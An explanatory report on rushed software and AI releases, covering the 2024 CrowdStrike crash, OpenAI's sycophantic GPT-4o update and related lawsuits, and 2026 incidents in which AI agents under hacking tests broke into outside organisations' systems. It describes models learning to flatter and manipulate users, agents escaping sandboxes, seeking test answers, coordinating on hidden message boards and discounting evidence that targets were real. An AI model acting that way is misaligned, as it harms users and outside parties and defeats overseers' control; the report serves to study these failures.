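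A small rise in the failure rate matters more when the number of changes also grows. If a company makes twice as many changes and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, it has 2.4 times as many failures to find and reverse. The music service Spotify has more than doubled its monthly changes with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). It responded by reviewing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo releases.

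### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software to some 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. Customers install a program called the Falcon sensor, which watches their computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. New code went first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of attack patterns, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, went straight to all customers so that the sensor could keep up with new threats.

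On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a new pattern file for Windows computers. It triggered a fault that had been in the sensor since February, when the company added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare with each pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as the patterns had a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", in the last position, because the sensor then did not read that item. One of the two new patterns in the July file required a particular value in position 21. The sensor tried to read a twenty-first item, ran past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows.

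CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got past each of the company's checks.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the new feature, with 12 cases | Every case had a wildcard in position 21 |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test pattern did not make the sensor read position 21 |
| Four earlier patterns in real use, March and April | They also had wildcards in position 21 |
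| Content Validator, a program that checks each file before release | Its logic assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items |

The Content Validator wrongly passed the July file because it checked the file against the written definition of the feature, which did not match the sensor that had to read the file. Staff had also come to trust the validator because four earlier patterns had worked. None of those patterns used the broken part, so no number of similar successes could have revealed the fault.

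CrowdStrike tested the feature thoroughly once, then relied on the validator instead of running each new pattern on a test machine before release. Loading the July file on a single Windows computer would very probably have revealed the fault. The failure is an example of a company classifying a risky change as harmless. A file that controls what code does can crash a computer just as the code can, although CrowdStrike stresses that the pattern files are configuration data and not code. The company released its code in stages but sent the pattern files to everyone at once, so customers who had stayed a version or two behind on the code still received the July file with everyone else.

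Speed matters in this business because customers are exposed to a new attack until they receive the pattern for it. The July file, though, was meant to collect information about possible new techniques, and the company has not described any attack under way that would have made a delay of a few hours dangerous.

### What a first stage of 1% would have done

CrowdStrike's report doesn't give the number of machines that crashed. The Hacker News (2024) puts it in the millions, and Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* mentions airlines, banks and health services among the victims. If CrowdStrike had released the file to 1% of computers first and waited for the results, 10,000 would have crashed for every million that did. The wait would have been short, because the computers crashed almost as soon as they loaded the file, and thousands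 of sensors going offline together would have been hard to miss.

Staging also limits the damage from rarer faults. Let a company have $N$ computers and give an update first to a share $s$ of them, chosen at random. If none of the first $sN$ computers crashes, then by the rule of three the risk of a crash is probably below $3/(sN)$. The number of crashes to expect when everyone gets the update is therefore at most about

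$$N \times \frac{3}{sN} = \frac{3}{s}.$$

With a first stage of 1%, that is about 300 crashes, whether the company has one million computers or ten million. The reasoning fails if the first group differs from the rest, as it may if it consists of the company's own laptops. It also fails if the fault takes longer to appear than the company waits between stages.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing pattern files in stages. It runs every new pattern on test systems first, then sends it to a small test group and to successively larger ones, pausing after each to observe the results. It also lets customers decide when and where to accept new files.

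### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired over days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The harm was detected much faster than in the other cases. It took six weeks to recognise clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and decades to recognise the harm to children from leaded petrol.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not fix those that had. The sensor stores pattern files on the computer's disk, and the part that crashed loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. A crashed computer would restart, load the same file and crash again, often before it could connect to the internet and download the corrected version. In those cases, someone had to remove the file from the computer by hand. On 29 July, ten days after the file's release, CrowdStrike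 reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

A company that can find a fault quickly can't always undo it quickly. When a web page fails, the company can restore the old version on its own servers, and every visitor gets it at the next click. But CrowdStrike's product ran on other people's computers, and the fault disabled the connection the company would have used to repair it. Collingridge's corrigibility requires that a fault be found quickly, undone quickly, and do little damage in the meantime. A company that can detect a fault within minutes but can't reverse it needs to be more careful before release than one that can do both, or at least to keep the first group to receive the update very small.

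### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations in the United States had technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists them with the cause each organisation gave. Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and an internal update interrupted Apple's App Store. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that carries classified information.

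The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them. The NSA's failure was the only one an official blamed on hasty patching. In October, researchers using AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and the authorities urged everyone to update at once. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network failed during scheduled maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, but Clayton's was a brief television remark rather than an engineering report like CrowdStrike's.

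Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. It traced the failure partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to deploy in the summer. The defect came to light during a server upgrade in November. CrowdStrike's mismatch had also gone unnoticed for months, in code that the company had released in stages. A gradual release can't reveal a fault that stays dormant until a later change triggers it.

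AI makes it harder to decide when to install a patch. It finds flaws faster, so organisations have more patches to install. Google has also reported that criminals use AI to work out which flaw a new patch repairs, which gives them a way into any computer that doesn't have the patch yet. An organisation may be attacked while it spends a week testing a patch, but if it installs the patch immediately, a fault in it may disable the organisation's systems.

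Let $q$ be the chance that a patch disables the computers it reaches, and $D$ the damage to each. Let $a$ be the chance per hour that attackers break into an unpatched computer, $H$ the damage when they do, and $t$ the hours that a trial would take. If the trial would catch the fault, it is worth the wait when

$$qD > atH.$$

Suppose that one patch in 1,000 is faulty in this way, that a trial takes four hours, and that a break-in is as bad as a crash. The trial is then worthwhile unless attackers are breaking into more than one in 4,000 unpatched computers every hour. Such an attack would be unusually intense, so a trial of a few hours will usually be sensible even for an urgent patch. A four-week trial would be worthwhile only if the hourly rate were below about one in 670,000. If a break-in does far more harm than a crash, as it might at an intelligence agency, both thresholds fall in proportion.

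### Where fast release is safe

Continuous delivery works well when faults appear quickly, the company can easily undo the change and engineers know what to measure. A shopping website meets all three conditions. If a change breaks the payment page, sales drop within minutes, an automatic alarm goes off and the company restores the old page.

Plenty of software lacks at least one of them. A change that lets strangers read private messages may produce no errors, and restoring the old version does not undo the exposure. A change that deletes customers' data is reversible only if somebody kept a copy. Kim, who is enthusiastic about AI coding, acknowledges that it has already led to deleted data and silently deleted tests. Losing tests is more insidious, because the next faulty change will then appear to pass.

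Clear measures are the condition that companies are most likely to wrongly think they have met. DORA's five measures cover whether a release works as its makers intended, so they would not have detected the harm to students' mental health when Facebook spread through American colleges. The Epic sepsis program would also have scored well on them, since it ran without crashing while it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at one hospital. Staged release does not help with such faults unless somebody measures the harm at each stage. A company can run a careful A/B test and still measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with an update to ChatGPT in 2025.

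## ChatGPT's GPT-4o: a disputed launch and a withdrawn update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a language model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024 and kept changing it over the following year. In April 2025 an update caused the model to flatter its users, and the company withdrew it within days. That summer, families of users who had died began to sue OpenAI, and many allege that it cut short the safety testing before the original launch. The update and the launch are separate cases, though people often confuse them. The length of testing had little to do with the flattery, and there is much less evidence about the launch than about the update.

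### How thumbs-up ratings taught the model to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model:

1. Engineers start from a base model that has learned to predict text.
2. They train it on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by other models.
3. They give it prompts, rate its replies with a set of reward signals, and adjust it so that highly rated replies become more likely.

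The reward signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

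A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user describes a weak business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with praise. On the older signals the frank reply scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. On users' ratings the frank reply scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the frank reply leads by

$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w,$$

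so training favours it as long as $w$ is below 37.5%. Suppose that ratings start with 20% of the weight and that two separate changes each add ten points. Either change alone leaves ratings at 30%, and the frank reply still wins. With both, the weight is 40% and training begins to favour praise.

The result in April went beyond compliments. OpenAI lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions among the effects.

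Researchers had described this danger in simulations before OpenAI ran into it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate users into rating them highly. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so the problem would hardly show in an average rating.

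### What each check measured

OpenAI did test the update, in several ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of flattery |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
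| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it "slightly off" |

Staff at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the company had researchers studying emotional reliance, but none of this work was yet part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't name flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

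The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery, so a longer test of the same kind would only have made the company more certain of a misleading result. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a more neutral AI. Those who got the flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet rated its replies as better.

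In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys praise at first may find it tiresome, or have acted on it, a few weeks later. A longer test might have detected this if someone had asked the same users again.

The only remaining warning was a vague feeling among OpenAI's own testers, and two sets of numbers looked good. Managers chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". In their defence, testers may often feel that a new version is odd when nothing is wrong with it, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens. But the update was meant to improve the model's personality, and nobody urgently needed it that week, so even a small chance that the testers had noticed something serious would have justified taking a few more days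 to ask questions.

### From release to reversal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. Over the next two days staff monitored early usage and reactions, while people posted examples of absurd praise online. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to lessen the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

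The problem took about three days to detect, and it was far easier to repair than CrowdStrike's because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly count it as a case of learning from use, since users found in a weekend what the company's checks had missed.

But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of them until Monday, at most 25 million people would have used the flattering version, which is still enough to produce complaints. So the speed of the rollout mattered, unlike the length of the testing. Restoring the old model could not undo whatever people had already done on the updated model's advice.

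OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when its metrics were good. It added tests for flattery and planned an early-access stage for users who volunteered to give feedback. It admitted that it had not announced the update because it had expected the effect to be subtle.

### What anyone has shown about the one-week test

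In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that three sources said OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new protocol for testing catastrophic risks to meet GPT-4o's May launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The testing took one week. According to the Sun Journal's version of the report, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun, and one source said "We basically failed at the process." The sources were anonymous. An OpenAI spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

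Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* in the Carrier case, which a mother brought over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to beat a Google announcement by a day. It also alleges that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time, which cut months of testing to a week. The complaint contrasts this with the more than six months of safety testing for GPT-4, the previous model, during which some dangerous abilities emerged only after two months.

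They also quote a tester who called the shorter schedule "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". The quotations come from an April 2025 *Financial Times* article, published eleven months after the launch, about how little time testers were getting for newer models, so they are evidence about the company's habits more than about GPT-4o.

The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's own safety report, casts doubt on the claim that all the testing took a week. More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. They had been testing for about two months when the model launched, and were still testing six weeks later. This was partly because the new voice mode came out after the text version, and the final phase of testing used the complete phone app.

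Some of the lawyers' evidence comes from a trial in spring 2026, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman had launched GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's deployment safety board. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. None of the testimony that the lawyers cite concerns how long GPT-4o was tested, and Toner had left the board six months before its launch. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* also quotes the judge as telling lawyers at the trial, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

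| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had about a week for the catastrophic-risk tests | Three anonymous sources | Reported in the press; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| OpenAI sent party invitations before those tests began | Anonymous sources | Reported in the press |
| Altman moved the launch forward and overruled safety staff | Lawyers for the families | Pleaded, with no source given for the overruling |
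| Months of safety testing shrank to one week | Lawyers for the families | Pleaded; outside testers had started in early March |
| Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Toner | Sworn testimony about a different model |

### Whether more testing would have helped

The tests that staff reportedly rushed were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Even if every allegation about the schedule is true, another five months of these tests would probably have revealed nothing about how the model treats a lonely person over hundreds of conversations.

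The chronology in the Carrier complaint also suggests that GPT-4o could easily have passed a longer test before its launch. The young woman began confiding in ChatGPT in March 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Her mother's lawyers write that ChatGPT went on replying appropriately throughout 2024, and they blame later updates for the change. If they are right, the version that OpenAI launched in May behaved acceptably with this user for seven months.

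The April 2025 update cannot be the whole explanation either. The lawyers illustrate the model's more servile tone with a reply dated 21 April, three days before the update began to reach users. She died in July, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it. If the model was at fault, GPT-4o had the problem before the update and still had it after the withdrawal.

The system card, which OpenAI published three months after the launch, reports that some early testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. OpenAI judged these instances harmless but said the effect needed study over longer periods. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol had also cleared a product and asked for long-term research. In a four-week trial with 981 people, published in March 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it.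 Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

### The lawsuits and their status

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and breaches of California's unfair competition law, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that these plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

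A San Francisco judge agreed in early 2026 to coordinate 12 cases and suspended them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination were wrongful-death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

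Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the number of suits over harm to users or people around them had quickly grown to more than 50 by early September. Most come from victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. They accuse the company of encouraging the attacker and of failing to alert the police to her conversations, which staff had seen and debated months earlier. The decision not to call the police was a failure of judgment after release, which more testing would not have prevented.

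Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general sued on the same day in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of hurrying from one release to the next without enough testing.

By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group in San Francisco had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court had yet ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, and the rulings so far were procedural. For example, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related case because the state proceedings would not resolve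 all of its claims.

OpenAI replied publicly to the Raine suit in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The company expressed sympathy and said the family had quoted selectively from the chats. It had given the court the full transcripts, along with "difficult facts" about the boy's mental health and circumstances. The statement does not mention how long the company tested GPT-4o.

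How long OpenAI tested GPT-4o may become legally important, depending on whether ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, or a product, as the families say. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which they have to prove that a defect caused harm but not that the company was careless. If it is a service, they will have to prove negligence, which would make OpenAI's conduct in the weeks before the launch central to the case.

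### How people noticed the harm

Users noticed the flattery because it was on their screens. Harm to a person's mental health was much harder to see, partly because the conversations were private. Families typically found out by reading the chats afterwards. The first lawsuit came 15 months after the launch.

A few clinicians had raised concerns earlier. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in an editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had treated 12 patients that year whose psychosis involved a chatbot. Case reports like Sakata's can reveal a pattern, as they did with the clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But psychosis is much more common than those clots, and a clinician has no comparison group. Some of the patients might have become ill anyway, with delusions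 about something else.

The same difficulty affects the deaths. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so one would expect roughly 45,000 such deaths a year among 500 million users of any product, even if it had no effect. A list of cases cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number. Some distressed people may well have got help because a chatbot urged them to seek it. Unlike patients harmed by a pill, the families have a written record of how the product behaved in each case. A court can use that record to judge whether the replies were acceptable, but it is harder to tell from it what would have happened without them.

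In October 2025, OpenAI published its first figures, estimating that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, these shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people already in distress may turn to it.

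They do show that the company could have looked for the harm before a launch. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the A/B test for the April update. If one user in a thousand got the new version, that would be 500,000 people. In any week, about 350 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 750 would have shown signs of suicidal intent. The test recorded whether users clicked thumbs-up, but staff could also have compared the replies that these at-risk users received from the old and new versions.

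Once OpenAI measured such replies, it could improve them. In the same October publication, it reported that clinicians had compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated version of its successor, GPT-5. The newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, depending on the type of conversation. The lawsuits have continued, however. One family in the San Francisco group is suing over the death of a 15-year-old boy in April 2026, when GPT-4o was no longer available to ordinary ChatGPT users.

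### The users who wanted it back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they found the new model cold, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. OpenAI retired it permanently in February 2026, despite more protests and petitions. The company said that only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day by then, though that could mean several hundred thousand people.

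This is a small instance of entrenchment. People had come to rely emotionally on one version of a program, and their objections delayed its withdrawal by six months, even though a replacement was ready and no refineries or engines had to change. Users missed the model's warmth and constant approval, which are close to the qualities that the plaintiffs call defects.

It would be unfair to treat every protester as a victim. People also used GPT-4o for writing and everyday work, and some said it had helped them through illness or isolation. An abrupt withdrawal may harm people who depend on the model, so the company had reason to give notice. But the most attached users are the most likely to campaign for a model, and they may include those it serves worst. Feedback from a product's fans also underrepresents people who stopped using it and excludes those who died.

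### Forecasting rare failures

Flattery was common in April 2025, so any test that looked for it would have found it. But a dangerous reply that occurs once in ten million conversations will almost never turn up in a test of a few thousand prompts, even though a product with hundreds of millions of users will produce it regularly.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, offers a way to estimate such risks. A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. For each prompt, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ that the reply will show a particular bad behaviour. This is more informative than an ordinary test, which records only whether the behaviour occurred. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply is riskier than one with a one-in-a-trillion chance, although both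 would pass an ordinary test.

The researchers then look at the riskiest prompts. As the number of prompts $n$ grows, the highest probability among them, $p_{\max}$, tends to rise in a regular way. Above a certain point,

$$\log(-\log p_{\max}) \approx a - b\log n,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fit to the test results. In plainer terms, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks $-\log p_{\max}$ by the same factor. Say that the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, and the worst of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is then about one in 460, and for a million prompts about one in 60. A developer could see the danger coming from a test in which every reply was harmless.

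Jones, Tong and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours that included giving out dangerous chemical information and seeking power. The method avoids some limits of the rule of three, which uses only the number of tests and failures. The forecast can still be wrong if real users write prompts unlike those in the test, for instance because some are trying to provoke the behaviour. Developers also have to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method would not have revealed a kind of harm that nobody at OpenAI was measuring.

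### Testing long conversations

Tests made of single prompts cannot detect faults that develop only over many exchanges. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short conversations and can weaken in long ones. For example, a model may recommend a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but respond worse after many more messages.

In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight language models with 16 scripted conversations they had written, in which a simulated user becomes gradually more delusional over 12 messages. All the models tended to go along with the delusions. They offered help or a warning in only about a third of the places where one was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they offered neither. The models did worse when the user hinted at a dangerous plan without stating it. The scripts simplify real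 use, because a real user reacts to what the model writes and may talk to it daily for months.

Developers can also take real conversations, remove personal details and have a new model write the next reply. This covers the subjects people bring to a chatbot, including ones no tester would think of. But the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model, so this method doesn't show whether the new model would have led the conversation somewhere else.

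The most direct test of slow harm would be a randomised trial that lasts for months. This would be easier to run for ChatGPT than for Facebook in its early years, because a chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends don't have it, so the company could assign individual people instead of whole colleges. According to the formula for sample size, each group would need about 6,400 people to detect an effect on mood of 0.05 standard deviations, and roughly 34,000 to detect a doubling in signs of psychosis or mania, from 0.07% to 0.14% of users in a week. Those numbers are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, though the volunteers would have to agree to answer questions about their health or let somebody study their chats.

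The main obstacle to learning about slow harms is the pace of releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. It would have updated the model at least twice before a six-month trial ended. To study slow harms, the company would have to update less often or keep some volunteers on an old version long after everyone else had switched.

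## AI agents that broke into outside systems during testing

Testing, the usual remedy for hasty release, can itself be unsafe. In the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. The models were working as agents, taking long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. Most of the tests measured how good a model was at hacking.

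Unlike people in a drug trial, who agree to take part and are monitored by doctors, the organisations in these cases had not agreed to be involved. Some did not know that anyone had entered their systems until an AI company told them months later.

### Hugging Face reports a break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On Thursday 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that earlier that week it had detected a break-in by a system of AI agents. The agents had taken many thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and passwords. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were.

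Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by using AI to sort its security alerts. Its staff then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran a publicly downloadable model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

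Five days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. During a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, they had broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

A later account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives a timeline. Agents first reached the internet against the rules on 26 May, during training. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access within days and saw an agent using an improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the hacking tests, and on 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the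 company linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

That alert came 54 days after the first forbidden internet access. Somebody had seen the problem almost at once, but the warning took most of that time to be passed on and understood. OpenAI might eventually have found the agents without Hugging Face's announcement, since the alert concerned its own network, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion.

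### Anthropic searches its old test runs

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

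All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that assesses AI models' hacking ability. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, and neither had the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach, so nobody was in a position to complain as Hugging Face had.

Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of such runs afterwards, as it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The three incidents involved six runs. If reviewers check a randomly chosen share $s$ of all runs, the chance that they include at least one of the six is about

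$$1-(1-s)^6,$$

which is 6% for a sample of 1% and 47% for a sample of 10%. Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. The open connection, however, was there whether or not a model used it, so somebody could have found it by checking the environment before the tests began.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other cases as serious as the four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

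### Cases at Meta, Google and a government tester

Meta's case became public in early August through a press report. Mann wrote in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that one of Meta's models had entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the break-in and blamed a mistake by Irregular that had given the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

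Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, also in a test that Irregular ran. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such incidents, notes that Google knew by July but confirmed the break-ins only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said the break-ins did not warrant an announcement because the model did no harm and stopped once it determined the companies were real.

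The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several developers, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would. In 122 attempts at two challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking actions it had not approved, some of them aimed at real people. The institute knew of no resulting harm. Two of the 19 instances involved an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), the tests began on 25 July, and the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

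| Case | First known event | Who recognised it, and when | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | 26 May | OpenAI's security staff, 19 July | 54 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, 13–15 July | 2–4 days |
| The same break-in, traced to its source | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three cases | April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 3–4 months |
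| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months |
| Google | May | Google, by July | Up to about 2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July or later | The institute, 28 July | 3 days at most |
| Meta | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Organisations that were monitoring their systems in real time discovered the break-ins quickly. The companies that took a long time already had the evidence in their own records but had not looked for it or had not understood it. In most of the other cases where a harm took months or years to recognise, somebody first had to collect the evidence.

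The table may leave out cases that nobody has found. Willison also lists a September report in which outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. The same researchers had found that agents in training were using public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents.

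### Faulty set-ups or outdated practice

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had built the test badly and the model had done roughly what they asked. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target, and it had been told that nothing outside the simulation was reachable. The Next Web likewise blames the supply chain for tests, because all four of Anthropic's incidents involved the same outside partner.

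If this is right, the remedies take little effort. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the internet off by default, check that it is off before every test, and monitor each run as it happens. Testers should also tell the model which systems it may attack, and confirm that each task can be solved. Confirming this might have helped at OpenAI, whose models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in.

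OpenAI puts more weight on the models' abilities. It had tested the isolated environment and believed it was sound, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. The company called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote in August that testing practices must keep pace with increasingly capable models. The British case also fits this view because it involved no faulty connection. The institute had chosen to allow internet access and had not told the agents how they could use it.

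Anthropic has since partly accepted this view. In September it withdrew its claim that Claude had simply believed the targets were simulated, and concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary. Its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that these rates may not carry over to real systems.

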